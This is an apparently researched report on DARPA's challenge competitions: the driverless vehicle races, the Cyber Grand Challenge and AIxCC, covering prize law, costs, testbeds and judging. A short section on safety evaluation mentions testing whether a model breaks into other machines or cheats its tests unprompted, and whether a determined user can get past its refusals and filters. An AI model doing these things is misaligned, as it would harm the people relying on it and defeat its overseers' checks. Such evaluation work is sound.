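# DARPA challenge competitions as publicly funded testbeds for AI

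## What the DARPA challenges were

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is part of the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The government founded it in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. Its program managers, who are specialists in their fields, define research programs and pay universities and companies to carry them out. DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2026 was $4.322 billion.

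DARPA does most of its work through contracts and similar agreements, but since 2004 it has also run competitions. It sets a task, prepares the course or collection of software, scores the attempts and pays the best performers. In three of these competition series, machines had to work without human help. The Grand Challenges, from 2004 to 2007, were races for driverless vehicles. In the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), from 2014 to 2016, computers attacked and defended software against one another. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), from 2023 to 2025, entrants' systems used large language models to help find and fix flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse.

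The table gives the dates and results. The figures for the vehicle races come from DARPA (2006), a report to Congress on the agency's use of prizes, and DARPA (2014), an account written for the tenth anniversary of the first race. The size of the CGC field comes from DARPA (2015). For AIxCC, the number of teams comes from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole contest, and the prize comes from ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research, ran AIxCC with DARPA.

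| Contest | Date | Task | Entrants | Top prize | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | March 2004 | Drive 142 miles of desert in under 10 hours | 106 applied, 15 started | $1 million | No vehicle finished; prize unclaimed |
| Grand Challenge | October 2005 | Drive 132 miles of desert in under 10 hours | 195 applied, 23 started | $2 million | Five finished, four within the limit; Stanford won |
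| Urban Challenge | 2007 | Drive through a mock city in moving traffic, obeying traffic rules | 11 in the final | $2 million | Six finished; Tartan Racing, led by Carnegie Mellon, won |
| CGC | 2014–2016 | Find, exploit and repair flaws in programs written for the contest | 104 registered, 28 in the qualifying event, 7 in the final | $2 million | ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, won |
| AIxCC | 2023–2025 | Find and repair flaws in real open-source software | 42 teams, 7 in the final | $4 million | Team Atlanta won |

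Only about a quarter of the 104 teams that registered for the CGC reached the qualifying event, so the number of working machines is a better guide than registrations to how much DARPA could compare.

### Prizes, grants and contracts

An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever first or best achieves a stated result. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress, contrasts such prizes with recognition prizes like the Nobel, which honour past work and set no goal. Inducement prizes are older than DARPA. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food for its armies. Nicolas Appert won in 1809 by heating food in sealed jars, and had to publish the method to receive the money.

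When an agency gives a research grant, it reads proposals, picks those it believes in and pays for the work whether or not the idea succeeds. Under a contract, it also chooses the supplier beforehand, but for specified work or goods. With a prize, it announces a target without choosing anyone in advance and pays only if someone reaches it, so the entrants bear most of the risk of failure. In 2004 no vehicle finished and DARPA kept its million dollars, though it had still paid to stage the race.

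Challenge competitions appeal to governments because they don't have to guess which team or technical approach will work. A government may also hear from people who have never applied for federal money, which DARPA wanted from the vehicle races. DARPA also told Congress that the format let it evaluate and compare many competing technologies directly. Even a race that prompted no new invention would show the agency how rival designs performed on the same ground on the same day.

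*Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* (Stine 2009) lists several objections to prizes: rivals may stop sharing what they learn, many teams may duplicate one another's work, and a good prize is hard to design and finance. DARPA addressed secrecy, at least partly, by requiring technical papers from the 2005 teams and publishing them. Duplication is harder to dismiss, since a race has many teams working on one problem, but whether it is wasteful depends on how much anyone knew at the outset. Mike Walker, the program manager of the CGC, defended the format by arguing that no approach was clearly best at the start. Several parallel attempts may well be worth their cost in that situation, but a contract seems more sensible when the right approach is already known.

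There is little evidence that prizes work better than other funding. The Congressional Research Service found limited information on how effective prizes are, and it cited experts who see them as a complement to grants and contracts rather than a substitute. DARPA has combined prizes with direct funding. Most CGC entrants funded themselves, but seven teams competed with DARPA funding, and in both cyber contests the agency paid teams for reaching the final as well as for winning it.

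### The prize authority of 1999

DARPA's legal power to give prizes dates from October 1999, when Congress added section 2374a to title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces. The section allowed the Secretary of Defense, acting through DARPA's director, to award cash prizes for outstanding achievements in research, technology development and prototypes. The work had to have a potential military use, and DARPA had to advertise widely for entries and choose winners competitively.

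Congress allowed DARPA to make no more than $10 million available for cash prizes in a fiscal year. Any competition that would award more than $1 million needed the approval of the under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics. DARPA also had to report on its prizes to the armed services committees of both houses and assess how well its methods of evaluating entries had worked.

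In 2003, DARPA decided to use its authority to award prizes to encourage work on driverless ground vehicles. Congress had by then set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The first race offered $1 million, the most DARPA could award without higher approval. After that race, the under secretary judged the format promising and authorised $2 million for the second.

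The authority was originally due to expire in September 2003, but Congress extended it four times and removed the end date in 2017, according to the amendment history of the U.S. Code's *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. In 2006 Congress moved the power from DARPA's director to the Pentagon's research chief and the acquisition heads of the military departments. In 2014 it replaced the annual ceiling with a $10 million ceiling on a single cash prize. AIxCC could not have run in the same way under the annual ceiling, because DARPA (2024) announced awards of $2 million to each of seven semifinal winners, or $14 million in one summer. The section is now numbered 4025. According to the legal notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, a law of December 2025 doubled the thresholds for higher approval to $20 million for a single prize and $2 million for a competition's total cash awards.

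### Testbeds, scoring and what stays behind

A testbed is an environment where organisers can run different systems on the same tasks and compare them. Scoring infrastructure is the rules, software, equipment and staff used to score a system's behaviour. In the 2005 race, the testbed was 132 miles of desert track with narrow gates, underpasses and a steep mountain pass. The scoring infrastructure included a wireless emergency-stop unit on each vehicle, which DARPA staff could use to halt the vehicle and record its travel time. In AIxCC, the testbed was a collection of open-source projects, most with flaws planted by the organisers. The scoring infrastructure included the computer service that received each team's answers and the formula used to score them.

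A testbed is much less useful without its scoring infrastructure. A desert course stops being a testbed once the crews and tracking equipment leave. A collection of flawed programs stays useful longer, provided someone has also kept the list of flaws and a way to check answers.

Four things can outlast a competition. The hardest to maintain is a place or running service, such as a test track or server, where a newcomer can still have a system scored. It needs staff and a budget every year. Data and software need far less. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive, for example, holds details of the 131 challenges in the qualifying event and the submissions of the top 13 teams, which researchers can study without further work by DARPA.

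A competition can also leave behind a metric or test procedure that others adopt long afterward, which the Congressional Research Service includes among the benefits that federal officials have attributed to prizes. DARPA credits the 2004 race with creating a community of engineers, students and amateur inventors, and it names TORC Robotics, whose vehicle finished the Urban Challenge, as a company that went on to develop autonomous vehicles for the Marine Corps.

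The word "legacy" can refer to a contest's effect on industry, the resources it leaves behind, or how much people use those resources. Assessments that don't separate these are usually too generous or too harsh. A contest may launch an industry but leave no working testbed, or it may leave an excellent archive that hardly anyone opens.

### A small example of a software flaw

The two cyber contests have their own vocabulary, which one imaginary program can explain. Suppose the program copies a customer's name from a file into a space in memory with room for 16 characters, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. If the name has 40 characters, the program writes past the end of the space, overwriting the data next to it, and crashes. An attacker who chose the extra characters carefully might be able to take control of the computer.

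The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. The file with the long name is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that shows the flaw is real. A patch is a change to the program meant to remove the vulnerability and leave everything else working. Here, one line that rejects names longer than 16 characters would be enough. Deleting the whole name-reading routine would also stop the crash but make the program useless, so a judge has to test a patch against both the PoV and ordinary files. A correct patch can still be poor if it slows the program down. Legitimate Business Syndicate, a group that ran hacking contests for human players, explained at the time that the organisers of the CGC qualifying event graded patches on running time and memory use.

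A common way to find such a flaw is fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzing tool might start from a valid customer file and keep altering it at random until one version contains a name that is too long. It usually works through a harness, a small program that feeds the test inputs into the software under test, in this case straight into the name-reading routine. Fuzzing takes few resources and no understanding of the code, but it struggles when only a very unusual input reaches the faulty line, such as when the program first requires a correct checksum (a number computed from the rest of the file). A system that can read the code has an advantage there, and Zhang and colleagues found that four of the seven AIxCC finalists used language models to produce inputs that get past such obstacles.

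A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that finds and repairs software vulnerabilities without human help. Given the customer program, it would have to find the missing check, produce the long-name file, write the extra line and test the result. CGC systems worked on compiled programs, which are in machine-readable form and don't include the programmer's original text. These programs ran on DECREE, a small operating system that DARPA built for the contest. AIxCC systems received the original text of real projects written in C and Java, two widely used programming languages.

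The flaw would be a synthetic vulnerability if the AIxCC organisers had created it by removing the length check from a real program, or a zero-day if it had been there all along without the program's maintainers knowing. Organisers know how many synthetic vulnerabilities they planted and can calculate what share a CRS found. Nobody knows the total number of zero-days, so a CRS that finds three may have found nearly all of them or very few.

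### Safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, will do, or can be made to do something harmful. These are separate questions, and a system may do well on one and badly on another.

An evaluator may want to know three things about a language model that is good at spotting errors like the missing length check. The first is capability, or whether the model can write a file that takes over the computer when it has good tools and plenty of attempts. The second is what the model tends to do. To test this, the evaluator gives it an ordinary job, such as tidying the customer program, and watches whether it breaks into another machine or cheats on its tests without being asked. The third is whether safeguards hold. The developer may have trained the model to refuse requests for attacks and added filters around it, so the evaluator plays a determined user who tries to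 get the attack anyway.

DARPA's cyber contests scored teams on capability. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second in AIxCC, teams earned points for finding vulnerabilities, proving that they existed and patching them correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy. Defenders repairing software and attackers breaking into it both need the first two skills, so a high score is evidence of a dangerous ability as well as a useful one.

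## What the competitions cost and who paid

DARPA's 2006 report to Congress gives the clearest account of what one of these competitions cost. The agency spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 desert race and another $2 million on the prize, so the prize was about a fifth of the total. Cost records for the later contests are less complete, but in the two with a usable total, the prizes were an even smaller share.

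### The desert races

DARPA spent the $7.8 million on contractors to plan and run the event, visits to teams, surveys of possible routes and their wildlife, radio and tracking networks, the qualifying event, the race itself, electronics lent to the teams, and 30 leased pickup trucks that followed the vehicles. In the last two weeks, when working days reached 18 hours, DARPA needed more than 200 people. They rode in the trucks, operated the emergency-stop transmitters, closed roads, towed broken vehicles and staffed a 40-person operations center. The communications network needed towers on four hilltops across 500 square miles. About 100 government employees worked on the event, none of them full time. DARPA's list of expenses doesn't mention their salaries, so the true cost was probably somewhat higher.

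The 2004 race cost more than the 2005 race, although fewer vehicles took part. Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) puts the cost at about $13 million including the $1 million purse, or about $12 million without it. Nobody finished the race. DARPA assigned 20 biologists to chart desert tortoise burrows along the route and put barriers around them. In 2005 it could refurbish much of the equipment it had bought the year before, including the emergency-stop system. That probably explains part of the saving and is a reason to run a testbed more than once.

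DARPA took the 2005 prize from its budget for land warfare technology, which also funded vehicles for the Army, so the prize competed with ordinary contracts for the same funds. The agency's budget records also contain a $6 million entry for "Grand Challenge Liability", made in September 2005 and reversed in December. It was presumably a reserve against accidents, since 23 driverless vehicles were about to drive across public land.

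### The Urban Challenge

DARPA budget records dated March 2026 list a total of $25.2 million for the 2007 race. The individual payments add up to almost exactly that amount: about $11.5 million for running the event, $10.2 million for contracts with 11 teams, and $3.5 million in prizes. Three contractors (SRS Technologies, Airborne Technologies and Strategic Analysis) received about $10.4 million of the running costs. DARPA also contributed its own labor, with 150 of its officials judging the races, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007).

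In 2005 DARPA barred entrants from charging expenses to a government contract, but for 2007 it awarded contracts to eleven teams, nine of them for about $1 million each and two for less. Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Virginia Tech, which took the first three places, all held one of these contracts. It is impossible to tell from the results whether the money helped them or DARPA had simply picked the strongest teams.

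New Atlas reported that DARPA planned to hand out trophies instead of cash because its prize authority had lapsed with the defense act for fiscal year 2007, which moved that authority to other Pentagon officials. In *R&D, DARPA style*, Kash also blamed tight budgets. By December 2006 the under secretary for acquisition, Kenneth Krieg, had approved prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $500,000. DARPA had signed the team contracts in September, so the funded teams were already committed to the race while the prize money was in doubt.

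### The Cyber Grand Challenge

According to the same records, the CGC cost $57.1 million, more than twice as much as the Urban Challenge. The records include $6.75 million in prizes, with $750,000 going to each of four teams that succeeded in the qualifying event and $3.75 million to the top three in the final. The other three finalists were probably among the seven teams that already had DARPA funding, which would explain why they did not receive the qualifying prize.

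If the total includes the prizes, as the Urban Challenge total does, about $50.3 million went to everything else: the funded teams, the DECREE operating system, the programs written for the contest, and the final event. The records don't show how much each of these cost, because the itemized payments stop in 2012.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA planned to award $18.5 million in AIxCC prizes, MeriTalk reported. By December the total had risen to $29.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023). DARPA had raised the number of $2 million semifinal prizes from five to seven and replaced planned research contracts for small businesses with seven prizes of $1 million each. The remaining $8.5 million was for the final, where $4 million went to the winner, $3 million to the runner-up and $1.5 million to the third-place team.

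The $7 million in prize money for small businesses worked much more like a grant. According to DARPA (2024), a panel of government experts scored each company's written proposal on feasibility, technical approach, plans for open-source release and overall quality. The seven winners were paid before the semifinal, which was the first test of their systems. Three of them did not reach the final, so $3 million went to companies whose systems fell short at that first test. That failure rate is ordinary for a grant program, but those three companies would have received nothing under a pure inducement prize.

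Trail of Bits came second, but its small-business award and semifinal prize brought its total to $6 million, the same as the winner, Team Atlanta, which had no small-business award. Theori finished third and received $3.5 million in total. The smallest total for any finalist was $2 million.

ARPA-H paid for part of AIxCC, but it's unclear which part. When ARPA-H joined in March 2024, DARPA (2024) announced that the health agency was committing an additional $20 million to reward top performers and help bring their technology into use. The announced prize total still stayed at $29.5 million that summer. Some of the ARPA-H money may have replaced DARPA's own, and some probably funded work after the contest, when the two agencies added $1.4 million in prizes for putting the systems to use.

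No usable public total exists for AIxCC. The entry in DARPA's budget records is $4.7 million, less than the prizes alone, so it must be incomplete. The largest known running cost is an agreement with the company Kudu Dynamics for the software environment in which DARPA tested the entrants' systems. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, lists a ceiling of $32.0 million, with $26.0 million committed. The test environment therefore cost nearly as much as all the prizes together, not counting staff, events or the writing of challenges.

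Computing was a small item by comparison. In the final, each of the seven teams had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits, according to Zhang and colleagues, for a total of $945,000. AI companies donated model credits, but reports disagree on how much. Sabin (2025), in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, reported that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave more than $1 million. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives $350,000 each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, or $50,000 per company for each team, and The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) gives the same figure. Three gifts of $350,000 make $1.05 million, so Sabin's figure is probably the combined total.

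DARPA's figures imply that each team received $150,000 in model credits, three times the amount Zhang and colleagues give for the final. Teams may have used the rest while developing their systems and in the three unscored rehearsal rounds. DARPA lists no donated cloud computing for the final, which suggests that public money paid for it.

The table sets the running costs against the prizes. The ratios are rough, because the totals don't all cover the same things.

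| Contest | Sponsor's total | Prizes paid | Other spending | Other spending per prize dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 race | About $12 million | None ($1 million offered) | About $12 million | About $12, against the prize offered |
| 2005 race | $9.8 million | $2 million | $7.8 million | $3.90 |
| Urban Challenge | $25.2 million | $3.5 million | $11.5 million to run it, $10.2 million to teams | $3.30, or $6.20 with team contracts |
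| CGC | $57.1 million | $6.75 million | $50.3 million, including funded teams | $7.50 |
| AIxCC | Unknown | $29.5 million | At least $26.0 million | At least $0.90 |

AIxCC has the lowest ratio partly because its other costs are mostly unknown, and partly because DARPA used prizes for work it had paid for by contract in 2007 and in the CGC.

### What the entrants spent

Entrants' own spending is harder to determine. According to Route Fifty, Carnegie Mellon's vehicle for the 2004 race took about $3 million in parts and labor, while the prize was $1 million. The Register (2006) reported that the most successful teams' vehicles cost well over $1 million and that the teams relied heavily on donated equipment. Stanford's 2005 team had about 50 members and backing from Volkswagen's research laboratory, the venture capital firm Mohr Davidow, Android and Red Bull, among others. Much of the cost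 therefore fell on companies and universities that would not receive the prize money.

The labor was probably worth more than the hardware. DARPA counted more than 1,000 people in the 43 teams that reached the 2005 qualifying event and noted that they gave up a good deal of their own time. If each person put in 500 hours worth $50 an hour (both numbers are guesses), their work was worth $25 million, or two and a half times DARPA's total spending.

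Anthony Tether, DARPA's director in 2004, told Route Fifty that the agency was getting back at least four or five times its investment in free research. On a cost of $12 million, that would be at least $48 million, or over $450,000 for each of the 106 applicants. That seems too high as a measure of what the teams spent, since the most expensive entry cost $3 million and DARPA turned most applicants away before the race. Tether may have meant the value of the research to DARPA rather than its cost to the teams, but that would be hard to check.

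Engineers were the main expense in AIxCC. The core team at Trail of Bits had 10 of them, according to DARPA (2025), while Shellphish, which grew out of the University of California, Santa Barbara, had more than 30 members. Ten engineers working full time from March 2024 to August 2025 would have cost about $2.8 million, assuming $200,000 a year each for pay and overheads. On that estimate, the $6 million Trail of Bits received was more than twice the cost of its engineers. A finalist with a team of the same size and only the $2 million semifinal prize would have lost money.

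All three winning teams planned to put most of their prize money into further research and development or to explore ways of selling their systems, CyberScoop reported. Team Atlanta decided to give a large part of its winnings to Georgia Tech so that the research could continue, according to The Record.

### The economics of the prize

Only a small part of what DARPA spent on its contests depended on an entrant succeeding. The prize was 20 percent of its spending on the 2005 race, 14 percent on the Urban Challenge and about 12 percent on the Cyber Grand Challenge. Entrants took on the risk of building a machine that might fail, but DARPA still carried the risk of building the test. It had to pay for nearly all the rest whether or not any machine worked, as it did in 2004, when no vehicle finished the course.

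A team can expect to make money from a competition only if the prize multiplied by its chance of winning is more than it spends to compete. If the 23 starters in 2005 had equal chances at the $2 million prize, each team's expected winnings were about $87,000. A team that spent $1 million on its vehicle needed a better than even chance of winning to expect a profit, and at most one team in a race can have that. Carnegie Mellon spent so much in 2004 that it would have lost $2 million even if it had won.

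So the prize money can't have been the main reason for entering, at least for the leading teams. They must have expected something else, such as publicity for their sponsors, training for students, research they wanted to do anyway, or later business. A competition sponsor with a glamorous problem therefore gets far more work than the prize would buy, but the same prize may attract very little effort if the task is dull or the results have to stay secret. Kash wrote that the Urban Challenge prizes attracted imagination that would otherwise cost taxpayers billions of dollars, but gave no calculation, and the known budgets don't support a figure anywhere near that high.

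Paying teams in stages makes entry less risky. AIxCC teams had about five months to build their systems for the semifinal. The seven that advanced received $2 million each to fund the following year of work, while the 35 that were eliminated had lost only those months. But the sponsor gives up some of the advantage of a prize, because it pays for promising systems as well as finished ones.

Duplicated effort can be worthwhile if the teams try different approaches. If each approach has a 10 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* approaches works is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 52 percent for seven teams and 91 percent for 23. Each additional team adds less than the one before. If all the teams use the same approach, their chances are no longer independent and the extra entries add little.

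Each additional entrant also costs the sponsor money. In 2005 DARPA sent two people to each of 118 teams to watch their vehicles drive a short test course. Its land permit allowed only 25 vehicles on the race route. Each finalist in AIxCC needed up to $135,000 of computing and model credits for a single scored run. A sponsor that wants many independent attempts therefore has to pay to test them, even when it pays nothing to build them.

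Budgets alone can't show whether DARPA got more for its money from the competitions than it would have from ordinary contracts. That would require comparing the entrants with similar teams doing the same task under contract. The Urban Challenge came closest because funded and unfunded teams competed on the same course, but the comparison is weak because DARPA chose which teams to fund.

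## The driverless vehicle races: course, qualification and judging

DARPA scored vehicles in both desert races by how long they took to drive the route, up to a limit of ten hours. Most of the agency's work went into making that time meaningful by keeping teams from learning the route in advance, and into preventing driverless vehicles weighing up to 20 tons from hitting anyone.

### The first desert race

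DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for 2004 defined the route as a corridor. Teams received a computer file listing waypoints (positions in latitude and longitude), the width of the corridor around each one and the speed limit. A vehicle that crossed the edge of the corridor was out of the race. The prize would go to the team with the best corrected time, meaning elapsed time with any adjustments the rules required.

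Timing the vehicles and enforcing course boundaries could not test for everything DARPA wanted. The agency gave the example of an enormous vehicle that drives in a straight line and breaks through whatever is in the way. Such a vehicle might win on time without any intelligence. DARPA therefore let the chief judge change the rules at any point, including to exclude an approach that would win the prize without the autonomous behavior the race was meant to encourage. This was a sensible defense against unforeseen loopholes, but it required entrants to trust the judge.

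Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went the farthest of the 15 starters, covering about 7 of the 142 miles before it took a hairpin turn too fast. According to a *Scientific American* article that DARPA quoted to Congress, one vehicle hit a fence, another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and some never moved. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) nevertheless called the race a technical success, because the best vehicles sustained speeds that nobody had demonstrated before. However, the course was too hard for comparing vehicles, because when the best entrant covers only 5 percent of the distance, the differences among the others are mostly luck.

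### Choosing the 2005 starters

DARPA had 195 applicants for the second race and room for 25 vehicles. It first asked for a five-minute video of each vehicle in operation, and 136 teams sent one. At least two members of DARPA's technical staff scored each video on criteria such as the vehicle's sensors and its suitability for the desert.

In May 2005 DARPA visited 118 teams for two and a half hours each. Every vehicle drove three times over a standard course of about 200 metres with turns and obstacles. The visitors assessed whether it stayed within the boundaries, avoided the obstacles and kept up a reasonable speed, and judged the team's management plan. Because the layout was the same everywhere, DARPA could compare vehicles from different states without bringing them together. It invited 40 teams to the next stage, then revisited nine others in August and admitted three of them.

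The 43 remaining vehicles went to the California Speedway in Fontana for an eight-day qualifying event. DARPA built a test course there with features it expected in the desert, including a narrow cattle gate, a steep hill, another vehicle to pass and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked GPS signals. Teams received the route in advance and had at least three attempts. About half of the vehicles completed at least one run, but only five completed every run. DARPA then picked 23 vehicles to start the race.

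### The 2005 race

The desert route was a held-out task, which organisers keep secret from entrants until they are scored on it. DARPA closed the area to teams on July 29, more than two months before the race, and released the exact route only two hours before each team's start. Without that secrecy, a team could have driven the route beforehand and built a vehicle that simply repeated the drive. During the two hours, some teams used maps and aerial images to set their vehicle's path and speed by hand, so a fast time partly reflected human planning.

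If a vehicle seemed dangerous, the crew in the pickup truck behind it could stop it with the emergency-stop radio. The command center, which watched all the vehicles on the tracking network, could also stop it. Vehicles left at five-minute intervals, generally with the best qualifiers first. DARPA subtracted any time a vehicle spent stopped on DARPA's orders.

Vehicles could be stranded or damaged during a pause, even though the clock was stopped. Cornell's vehicle rolled against a guard rail during a pause and had no working software for reversing, which ended its race at mile 9. A brake motor on CajunBot, from the University of Louisiana, burned out during a pause of about fifty minutes.

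Five vehicles completed the 132 miles. Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles and one from Gray Team, a group backed by a Louisiana insurance company, finished within about 40 minutes of Stanley's time. TerraMax, a 30,000-pound truck from the manufacturer Oshkosh, had covered about 80 miles when DARPA stopped it at sunset to protect the crew behind it. The truck sat in the desert overnight with its engine running and finished the next day, well over the ten-hour limit. The other 18 vehicles broke down, got stuck or left the course between mile 1 and mile 81. All but one of the starters beat the best distance of 2004.

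One finisher was enough to prove that a machine could drive 132 miles of desert, but learning how often any of the vehicles could do it would have taken repeated runs. Stanley won by 11 minutes, less than 3 percent of its total time, and since each vehicle drove the route only once, nobody knows whether it would have won again. The speed limits also meant that even a perfect drive would have taken about six hours, which left little room for difference between the best vehicles' times.

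Hardware faults weaken DARPA's description of the contest as largely a software race in which every starter was mechanically capable of finishing. A loose wire disabled one vehicle's laser scanner at mile 26, and another vehicle stopped at mile 39 after a steep hill upset the oil sensor in its generator. Distance covered was a good measure of whether the whole machine worked, which is what an army would care about, but a rough way to rank navigation software.

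### Whether early scores predicted the final

DARPA reported to Congress that scores for the videos, the site visits and the qualifying event all correlated with performance in the race, and that the correlation was high for the qualifying event. The agency took this as validation of its evaluation methods but gave no figures.

DARPA's posted results from the speedway allow a rough check of how well qualifying predicted performance in the race. The track had 50 gates, so a vehicle could pass at most 200 over four runs. The four vehicles that passed the most gates (Stanley, the two Carnegie Mellon vehicles and TerraMax) all finished the race. Only one of the other 19 starters finished, Gray Team's vehicle, which had passed 79 gates and came fourth. Across all 23 starters, the correlation between rank by gates passed and finishing order in the desert is about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement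 and 0 is no relationship. Without the top four qualifiers, it is roughly zero. Intelligent Vehicle Safety Technologies' vehicle, for example, passed 184 gates but went only 14 miles in the race.

By this measure, the qualifying event was therefore good at identifying the best vehicles but nearly useless for ranking the rest. DARPA also considered running time and obstacles, and its ranking may have predicted the race better than gates alone. The calculation leaves out the 20 vehicles that DARPA rejected at the speedway. Many of them could barely complete a run, and if they had also done badly in the desert, including them would probably raise the correlation.

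The vehicles DARPA rejected never raced, so there is no way to check those decisions, or to tell from a correlation among the starters how many good vehicles it turned away. Team Jefferson, from Virginia, passed 111 gates and was left out, while a vehicle from the research organisation MITRE passed 54, was admitted and covered one mile.

DARPA had evidence that vehicles that did well on a short course with gates and a tunnel also tended to do well on a long one with gates and underpasses. This supports the speedway trial as a valid way to choose starters for the desert race. It is much weaker evidence of how the vehicles would drive in snow, in traffic or around people. DARPA acknowledged in the same report that building vehicles able to operate safely in all environments remained a challenge, and that future missions would put them close to people in cities.

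### The Urban Challenge course

DARPA held the third race in November 2007 on the streets of the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Vehicles now had to share the road with one another and with human drivers.

According to PAVE's *2007 Urban Challenge*, an account by Princeton's team, 53 of the 89 teams that applied received a site visit. To earn a visit, a team had to submit a video of its vehicle making an emergency stop, following a lane and passing a parked car. DARPA invited 35 teams to another eight-day qualifying event at the base. It had planned for 20 finalists but accepted only 11, mainly because people would be driving and judging among the robots.

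DARPA divided the qualifying event into three areas. In the first, vehicles had to merge into two-way traffic and turn across it. Officials recorded times, and the professional drivers who made up the traffic honked at aggressive moves. Robots hit only one of the traffic cars in eight days. The second area was a 2.8-mile course with lanes to follow, parked cars to avoid and a parking space to enter and leave. In the third, vehicles met other cars at four-way stops and had to work out whose turn it was. They then had to make a U-turn and find another route when a road was blocked.

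Officials' opinions already mattered at this stage. Stanford's car had to repeat the merging test, and the Stanford Racing Team recorded that DARPA's director, Tony Tether, called the second attempt a success after the car completed three flawless loops in just over three minutes.

For the final, DARPA gave each team two files. The first, released a day or two beforehand, was a map of the road network with its lanes, stop lines and parking spaces. The second, released five minutes before the team's start, listed the checkpoints its car had to visit, in order. The car had to choose its own route between checkpoints, so a team couldn't plan the drive by hand as some had in 2005. Each car had six hours to complete three missions totaling roughly 55 to 60 miles.

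DARPA put 30 Ford Tauruses with professional drivers on the same streets as the robots, and a chase vehicle followed each robot. The traffic made the test more realistic but less uniform. Teams had different missions, and the difficulty of an intersection depended on which other vehicles were there when a robot arrived.

### Judging conduct

The judges used the 2007 California Driver Handbook, Route Fifty reported. The agency's technical criteria, which Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) reproduced, covered matters such as speed limits, excessive delay, collisions, stop lines, following distance and the order of crossing at intersections. Judges converted violations into time penalties, so the score was still a number of minutes:

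adjusted time = elapsed time − pauses the vehicle did not cause + penalties

Officials could remove a vehicle that was too dangerous or blocked the road. Staff around the course noted unsafe behavior as it happened. In the eyewitness report *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, Oren described an aircraft that circled all day so that officials could replay incidents and decide whether they had been unsafe. The officials then worked through the night before naming a winner.

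Five cars were eliminated during the first mission. TerraMax sat still for about twenty minutes in a parking lot, then accelerated over a curb toward an old store building before DARPA stopped it. The University of Central Florida's car drove into a carport. DARPA removed two others for going too slowly and holding up traffic. The fifth, Caroline, from the German team CarOLO, left the race after a collision with MIT's car.

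The other six finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won with an adjusted time of just over four hours, 19 minutes better than Stanford's Junior and 26 minutes better than Virginia Tech's Odin. The Register reported that the cars from Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania finished after the six-hour limit, and Urmson and colleagues noted that all three had needed some human intervention.

In DARPA's archived account, Junior crossed the finish line a minute before Boss, but DARPA's current page says Boss arrived first and Junior 19 minutes later. The archived account is probably correct, since Oren also saw Junior finish first. The 19 minutes seems to be the difference between their adjusted times, not their arrival times.

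According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Carnegie Mellon/GM Team Wins $2 Million Urban Challenge* (2007), Tether said that none of the three prizewinners lost marks for traffic violations. Judging conduct therefore removed the worst cars but did not separate the best, so the prizes were decided by time. The winners still made mistakes. Boss made two unnecessary U-turns, and a GPS error sent Odin partly off the road for short periods. The judges must have either missed Odin's excursions or considered them too minor to penalise.

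### Why safe driving was harder to score than speed

A shorter time is always better, but the judges had to penalise cars that waited too long as well as cars that pushed into traffic, so they had to decide how a sensible driver would behave in each situation. They also had to decide which car was responsible when two got in each other's way.

For example, Cornell's car, Skynet, had stopped in the road when MIT's car, Talos, came up behind it. Talos treated Skynet as a stationary object and pulled out to pass, but as Talos moved back into the lane, Skynet drove forward and they collided. Tether said afterward that officials had not determined which team was at fault, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge* (2007). The two teams later combined their data to investigate. In *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues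 found causes in both designs. MIT's software, for instance, treated an object as moving only above 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), because a lower threshold made too many fixed objects appear to move. It could therefore treat a slowly moving car as stationary, which a judge watching from the roadside could not have seen.

Fletcher and colleagues listed seven collisions or close calls between robots, two of which ended in contact. In several cases, DARPA staff paused the cars by radio before they could touch. This was the right thing to do, but it left the judges guessing about the outcome they were supposed to score, since they couldn't see whether the cars would have stopped by themselves.

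DARPA's interventions could also create hazards. Staff once paused the University of Central Florida's car so that Pennsylvania's could pass it. The Pennsylvania team had not programmed its car for a stopped vehicle in the lane it was about to enter, so staff had to pause that car too. Not every team seemed to get the same help. After Cornell's car had been stuck for about 15 minutes, DARPA let the team drive out and reset it. The Register's *Living with robots* (2007) asks why TerraMax was not given the same chance.

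Turning violations into minutes creates a further problem, because a team can gain time overall by breaking the rules. If driving more aggressively saves ten minutes and incurs a five-minute penalty, a team that wants to win should accept the penalty. Oren overheard a Carnegie Mellon team member on the radio suggesting roughly that they turn up the speed and let the judges penalise the car for aggressiveness. Boss received no penalty, so if the team took the gamble, it succeeded. DARPA could have discouraged this with very large penalties, but then a single disputed call might have decided the race.

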